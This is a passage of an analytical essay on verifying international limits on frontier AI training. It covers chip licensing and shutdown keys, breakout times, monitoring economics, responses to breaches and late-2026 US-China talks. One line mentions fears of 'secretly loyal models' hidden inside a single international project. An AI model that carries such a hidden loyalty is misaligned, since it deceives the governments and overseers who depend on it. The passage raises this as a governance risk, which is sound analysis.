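| Limits on keeping data | In use for personal data in Europe; designed only for verification records |
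| Review by courts | In use within countries, but weak for export controls |

Baker and colleagues would apply verification only to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, which leaves out almost everyone. Executive Order 14110 set an even higher threshold. According to Ansari, its reporting rule for clusters began at 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s. MIRI's draft would register clusters above 16 H100s, a threshold about 6,000 times lower. A high threshold is the simplest protection for universities, hospitals and small firms, but it is also the one that better training methods erode.

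Open designs would let each side look for hidden functions before agreeing to use a device. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing their proposed guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for security chips. Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it, so both sides would still need to examine samples of the finished devices.

The effect of *split keys* depends on what happens when the holders do nothing. Cryptographers can divide a signing key so that, for example, any three of five holders can sign together. If the key authorises a shutdown, requiring more signatures makes abuse harder. But if it renews licences that otherwise expire, requiring more signatures makes abuse easier, because fewer holders have to refuse in order to stop every chip. One refusal is enough if all five must sign, while it takes three if any three can sign.

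If an agreement between only the United States and China required both to sign each licence renewal, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, either could license itself beyond the limit. To avoid both problems, the parties would need other governments to hold signing keys, and would have to agree on which ones were neutral. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any enforcement action, and advise caution about tools that both check compliance and enforce it.

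The most direct protection against remote shutdown is to build chips that can't be shut down remotely. The chips could still send reports, and if a report didn't arrive, the verifier would send inspectors. The operator would then switch off disputed machines in front of witnesses, as MIRI's draft already requires when checks fail. This makes coercion from a distance much harder, but it also slows the response to real cheating.

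Some designs automatically limit what the verifier keeps. In MIRI's network taps, for instance, the verifier keeps only hashes while the prover keeps the traffic, so the verifier has little to steal or reinterpret later. Daley would make this a general rule, which he calls filterability, under which the prover should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He accepts that no such rule can bind intelligence agencies, which will draw their own conclusions from other sources.

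*Courts* protect some of the parties. A company that the European Commission fines under the AI Act can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. American law largely exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary judicial review of government agencies. The January bill would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, but that power would not help a foreign customer whose licence the Commerce Department refused. Under a treaty, a wronged government could complain to the treaty's council, but a veto might stop the case.

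Nobody can tell from a design whether these safeguards would hold, so Daley proposes that the two sides test them together before they take fixed positions in a treaty negotiation. Laboratories, chip makers and security experts would measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. If publishing the results would teach people how to evade detection, a panel that both sides trusted could keep the methods secret and release only the conclusions. The panel would, however, be one more body whose members both governments had to trust. As a precedent, Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the nuclear test-ban treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing.

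### Compared with owning the models

A body that owned all frontier models would have to stop everyone else from building them, so it would need many of the same powers as the operators of a verification system and would leave outsiders little more privacy than a treaty would. It would have less reason to read private laboratories' records, because none of those laboratories would be developing frontier models. But its leaders would also control the models themselves. They could use the most capable AI in existence to break into networks, sway elections or design weapons, whereas the operators of a verification system could at most learn secrets and stop other people's work.

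The abuses also differ in how quickly anyone would notice them. A government whose data centres were shut down would know within minutes, could protest and could begin replacing the chips. The secretly loyal models that Hadshar and Davidson fear in a single project might never be discovered. Spying through a verification system would be just as hard to detect, so a right to audit the auditors matters more for registers and logs than for shutdown.

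Supporters see verification as a way to keep power dispersed, because several companies and states would go on owning advanced models and each would hold evidence about the others. Verification might even reduce powers that governments use today. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts chip exports to more than a dozen countries, which also affects harmless users there. If the United States could check how buyers used the chips, it could permit many of those sales. Harack adds that a country importing AI services could use the same tools to confirm that a foreign supplier was not keeping its citizens' data, giving the weaker party a check on the stronger one.

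The opposing view is that control of chips centralises power over AI, whoever owns the laboratories. Ansari quotes a description of American export restrictions, which came into force without any treaty, as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips. Someone who can deny chips to everyone else could centralise AI development without owning any models at the outset. Suppose the operator of a worldwide licensing system exempted 1% of the 20.2 million chips counted by Epoch AI and let the other licences lapse. At the speed of H100s and 40% utilisation, the exempt chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, some sixty times the EU's threshold. The operator would then have the world's only frontier project, without any vote to create one.

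Both views describe a possible system. The systems differ in whether the tools can stop a chip or only report on it, and in whether the holder of the keys has its own laboratories or answers to a government that does. A treaty under which rivals exchange narrow reports would disperse power more than any single project could. Expiring licences controlled by one government would come close to creating such a project, and a government that already had strong laboratories would gain the most from misusing the licences.

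The more worrying version is more likely in the near term. Ansari rates cloud companies' records as deployable now and identity checks as near-term, while joint control of enforcement is speculative and has no prototype. A regime that began in the next few years would therefore have most of the surveillance before it had joint control, and most of that surveillance would run through American companies.

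## Would a breach be found in time to respond?

The checks are worth what they cost in privacy and power only if they reveal a breach while other states can still act on it. How long that leaves depends on the breakout time:

> breakout time = FLOP in the run ÷ (chips × useful FLOP per second of each chip)

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, so a site with 100,000 of them would perform 4 × 10^19. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the site about 29 days, and a run of 10^25 about three days. It would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 in about seven hours.

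No inspector could react in the seven hours the site needs to cross the ceiling, but if models become dangerous only at 10^26 FLOP, the site would need another four weeks to train one. Scher and colleagues set their thresholds low partly to create this kind of delay. Better training methods shorten it. If they cut the compute needed sixfold each year, then after two years the site could train an equally dangerous model in 19 hours.

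### From the alarm to a decision

Here is a rough timetable for a declared site where an alarm turns out to be real. Two of the figures are assumptions because nobody has run such a procedure.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A power meter raises an alarm | 10 minutes | Simulations of a site meter |
| Trusted chips recompute the declared work | 1 day | Assumption |
| The accused state answers an inquiry | 5 days | Deadline in MIRI's draft |
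| Inspectors visit | 2 days | 24 hours' notice, as in the IAEA's strongest agreements, and a day on site |
| Other governments decide what to do | 14 days | Assumption |

The steps take 22 days when done one after another. In a run of 10^26 FLOP, that leaves one week for the response to take effect. A run of 10^25 FLOP would end before the accused state had to reply to the first letter.

Two weeks for the political decision is probably optimistic. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. Governments will also be reluctant to skip steps, because most alarms from a large site are likely to be false.

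The parties could save time by agreeing on the first response beforehand. MIRI's draft partly does this by requiring operators to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify, and states to halt any banned run they discover. If the disputed chips are switched off on the first day, the other steps can take as long as they need, and governments only have to decide whether to allow the chips back on. However, honest operators lose computing time whenever their chips are switched off by mistake.

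The timetable does not apply to hidden sites, which have no meter to trigger an alarm, but training at these sites is slower. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in four weeks but would need about nine and a half months to reach 10^26, so satellites, informants and spies would have a long time to find it before it reaches 10^26.

### Expelling the inspectors

A state might also cheat openly by sending the inspectors home, disconnecting the sensors and starting to train. The breach would be obvious without statistical tests, but there might be little time to respond. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002, almost four years before its first bomb test, and even that much warning was not enough to stop it. With 100,000 chips already installed, the equivalent warning for AI would be about a month.

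A government could claim that it had expelled the inspectors for spying. In War on the Rocks, Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. If they counted loss of access as a significant breach, nobody would have to prove why the government expelled the inspectors.

A state could finish the example run within a month because its monitored chips are already installed in its own buildings. If it had to buy chips and build a data centre first, it would need at least five months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around 4 months to build, and that the fastest planned one-gigawatt site will take 12. Sealing racks or switching them off would add little delay, since breaking a seal takes seconds. Removing the fast cables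 between servers would add more, provided the other side held the cables.

States can also leave lawfully. Most arms treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI treaty, which is shorter than the period in most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. He chose it so that members could stay ahead of an outsider who had just obtained enough chips and was starting to build. Four months is less suitable for a member that already has a large site, because it could finish a prohibited training run in the first month. The limits and inspections would have to stay in force until the notice period ended, but a state that had decided to leave would have little reason to respect them.

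### Would a single project be safer from this?

A secret run would be difficult in a single international project, because it has staff from every member inside it. But a government could openly seize the sites on its soil. If the project had a million H100s and kept half of them in the United States, as in MacAskill's plan, a US government that took over those sites could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days. It might also get the project's existing model, and training that further would take much less compute. MacAskill's kill switches and split keys are meant to prevent this, but nobody has shown that they would work against a state that had the hardware.

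*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the international agency spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs. The same reasoning counts against MAGIC's single facility, because the host could seize everything at once, and the other members, having given up frontier training, would have nothing to respond with.

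A treaty does not remove the danger of seizure either. Most AI chips are in American data centres, and the US government could commandeer them even if they were metered under a treaty. A central project mainly makes secret cheating harder. For both a central project and a treaty, the effect on open cheating depends on where the chips are.

### A warning time that shrinks

Breakout also gets faster during a treaty if owners are allowed to keep buying chips. If the example site doubled its chips every six months, it would have 1.6 million after two years and could complete 10^26 FLOP in under two days.

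*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds this growth into an economic model of a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The model estimates how long a follower that secretly resumed development would take to catch up with the paused leader, a period longer than a single training run. At the start of the pause, catching up would take 12 months. This is longer than the six-month gap because the follower gets 81% of its early progress by copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

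In the model, computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, even though nobody is training new AI models with it. So a secret programme that starts one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. An inspection system that found cheating within ten months would be fast enough on the first day of the treaty but too slow a year later.

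Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would need and be willing to pay for. If monitors make *m* findings a month on average, they catch a secret advance within a window of *w* months with this probability:

> chance of catching it in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

With the payoffs that Gan chose, a country stays honest if m × w, the monitoring rate times the window, is at least 0.383, which means a 32% chance of being caught. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Each country will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, because beyond that the agreement's costs exceed its benefits. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months. In the example, the window falls below that after 18.9 months. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

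Rivals that are closer together have less time to find a breach and respond. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, no agreement could start at the baseline cost of monitoring.

Gan derives these dates from invented payoffs and presents them as illustrations. The direction seems much more reliable than the dates, since it follows from letting chips accumulate. In the model, a 32% chance of being caught deters cheating by making it unprofitable on average, but 68% of attempts would still succeed. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, over three times what either country would pay for. Governments that feared a catastrophe from one successful breach might pay far more than Gan assumes, or might refuse the deal.

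### What other states could do about it

Research on verification has concentrated on finding violations. Wasil and colleagues, for example, left the choice of proportionate responses to future work. The responses researchers have discussed have different deadlines. A shutdown or sabotage has to come before the run ends, because the finished model fits on a few drives. Rivals can wait somewhat longer to resume their own training, as long as the violator has not yet made its lead permanent. Sanctions and chip embargoes are unlikely to stop a run that takes a month, and work mostly by deterring other governments from future violations.

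*Matching the breach* means that a government resumes large training runs itself. It needs no allies and no proof that would convince outsiders, but it must have kept its chips and engineers ready. Taking chips away to reduce the risk of breakout would therefore also make it harder to respond this way.

The threat to restart must also be credible. In Gan's model, a country gains from restarting only if the strategic position it would recover, allowing for the chance that it does not survive the race, outweighs the extra cost and danger. In the main example it does, by 1.2 to 0.8. But Gan also tries the much higher risks of the scenario the model is based on, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With those risks, the leader would rather let its rival go ahead alone, and its threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research during the pause. The governments that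 most want a pause, because they think AI is very dangerous, may therefore be the least able to make a credible threat to end it.

Matching a suspected breach is riskier when the finding is uncertain, because a mistaken restart could destroy a working agreement. With the invented values in the earlier two-state example, restarting is the better choice only if the state is more than 70% sure that its rival has cheated, assuming a mistaken restart would lead the rival to race too.

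*Cutting off chips* requires control of the supply. The United States and its allies have some control over China's supply, and much more than China has over theirs. A cutoff would not affect chips already installed. A country also cannot threaten a punishment it is already using, and Washington already limits China's supply. Its November rule on overseas data centres was meant to close a loophole in those limits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An embargo based on a disputed power reading would also be hard to justify to allied chip makers, who would lose sales.

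*Sanctions* need a coalition whose members can show evidence of a breach to their own parliaments and companies, but much of the best evidence would come from spies or confidential inspections. The UN Security Council could not impose sanctions on the United States or China, since each has a veto. Finke, who assumes that neither side can switch off the other's computers, concludes that the great powers would face only minor material pressure to keep an agreement, and that their main reason to comply would be to avoid damage to their reputations. He adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and that nobody knows whether they will.

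*Shutdown* would be the fastest response if each side held keys that the other's chips needed to keep working. Those keys do not exist yet, and they would carry the dangers of coercion described earlier. Without them, a shutdown depends on the accused government cooperating. A temporary shutdown suits uncertain evidence better than any other response, because the parties can reverse it within hours if the alarm was false. But a government that had switched off working data centres for several false alarms would eventually refuse to do so again.

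The last resort is sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a deterrence regime modelled on nuclear deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would try to build a superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the attempt by covert sabotage, open cyberattack or, in the extreme case, a physical strike. The paper presents this as a dynamic that may soon exist between great powers and says it is not calling for attacks.

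MAIM could operate without a treaty, but states would still need much of the information a treaty would require. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage requires clear red lines that rivals can monitor, and the ability and will to attack. Security at AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model, but weak enough for foreign governments to spy on and sabotage them. A treaty that protected model weights would make sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert methods, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which it considers dangerously unstable.

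It is also unclear whether sabotage would delay training for long. A developer that saved regular checkpoints could resume from the last good one, so a single attack might set it back a few days. Because covert attacks are deniable, governments might be tempted to launch them on weak evidence, and an attack on an innocent site would break the peace that the treaty was meant to keep.

### Agreeing only to give notice

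Some of these difficulties shrink if the agreement requires less. Under the declaration agreement that Daley considers, each side would give notice of a large run before it starts and let the other monitor it. The agreement would forbid nothing else. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both countries would compare reports from these records with lists of chips and request access if they did not match. Other countries with large numbers of chips would also have to cooperate.

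Daley calls such warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap". It is easier to agree on, mostly because neither country has to stop. A cheat also gains much less, only secrecy, because it could have trained the same model openly. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's inequality, monitors had to catch a third of secret efforts. If the prize fell from 40 to 10 and the value of the deal from 10 to 5, they would need to catch only about 11%. These values are again invented, and the result depends on how far each one falls. A wrongly accused state can settle the matter by declaring what it is doing.

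One precedent is a 1988 agreement that required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches but did not limit the number of launches.

Daley thinks a declaration rule is plausible if both countries expect development to continue, neither believes that a small lead would last, and the disadvantages of an emergency effort to catch up outweigh the benefit of concealment. If a large lead could become permanent, the leading country would gain nothing by warning the other.

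The bargain gives up the main purpose of a cap. If each side must give 30 days' notice, a rival would have 59 days before a 10^26 FLOP run at the example site produced a model, but no right to stop it. The rival might use those days to start a bigger run of its own, so the warning could speed up the race. Notice also doesn't protect anyone from a properly declared model that turns out to be dangerous. Undeclared chips remain a problem, although missing some of them would matter less.

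### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed only to talk. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had explained which incidents would qualify or what it would tell the other.

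The governments can use the channel to share only what they know. Lee and Hedlin (2026) note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Spanish-language commentary, that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has far more authority over its companies, but it splits the job among several ministries and agencies. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

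On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific economies. By then the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of serious incidents, but it was still unclear what it would cover or how it would work.

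In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

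The most definite result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA did not find this understanding in any of the written statements. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be extremely hard to verify, since a weapon looks the same whether or not a person approved the shot.

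Experts have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published the paper by Shih and colleagues. It discusses how to turn broad aims of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims, and how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. The paper commits neither government to anything, and Shih and colleagues offer it as preparation for more capable systems, which may need more ambitious measures.

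Military contacts have also grown, which would matter if a suspected breach turned into a crisis. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November. The two sides have been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but slowly, because the American administration was divided over it.

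As of early December, the leaders' next chance to go further was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF (2026). The unfinished business AsiaOne listed for that meeting was tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.
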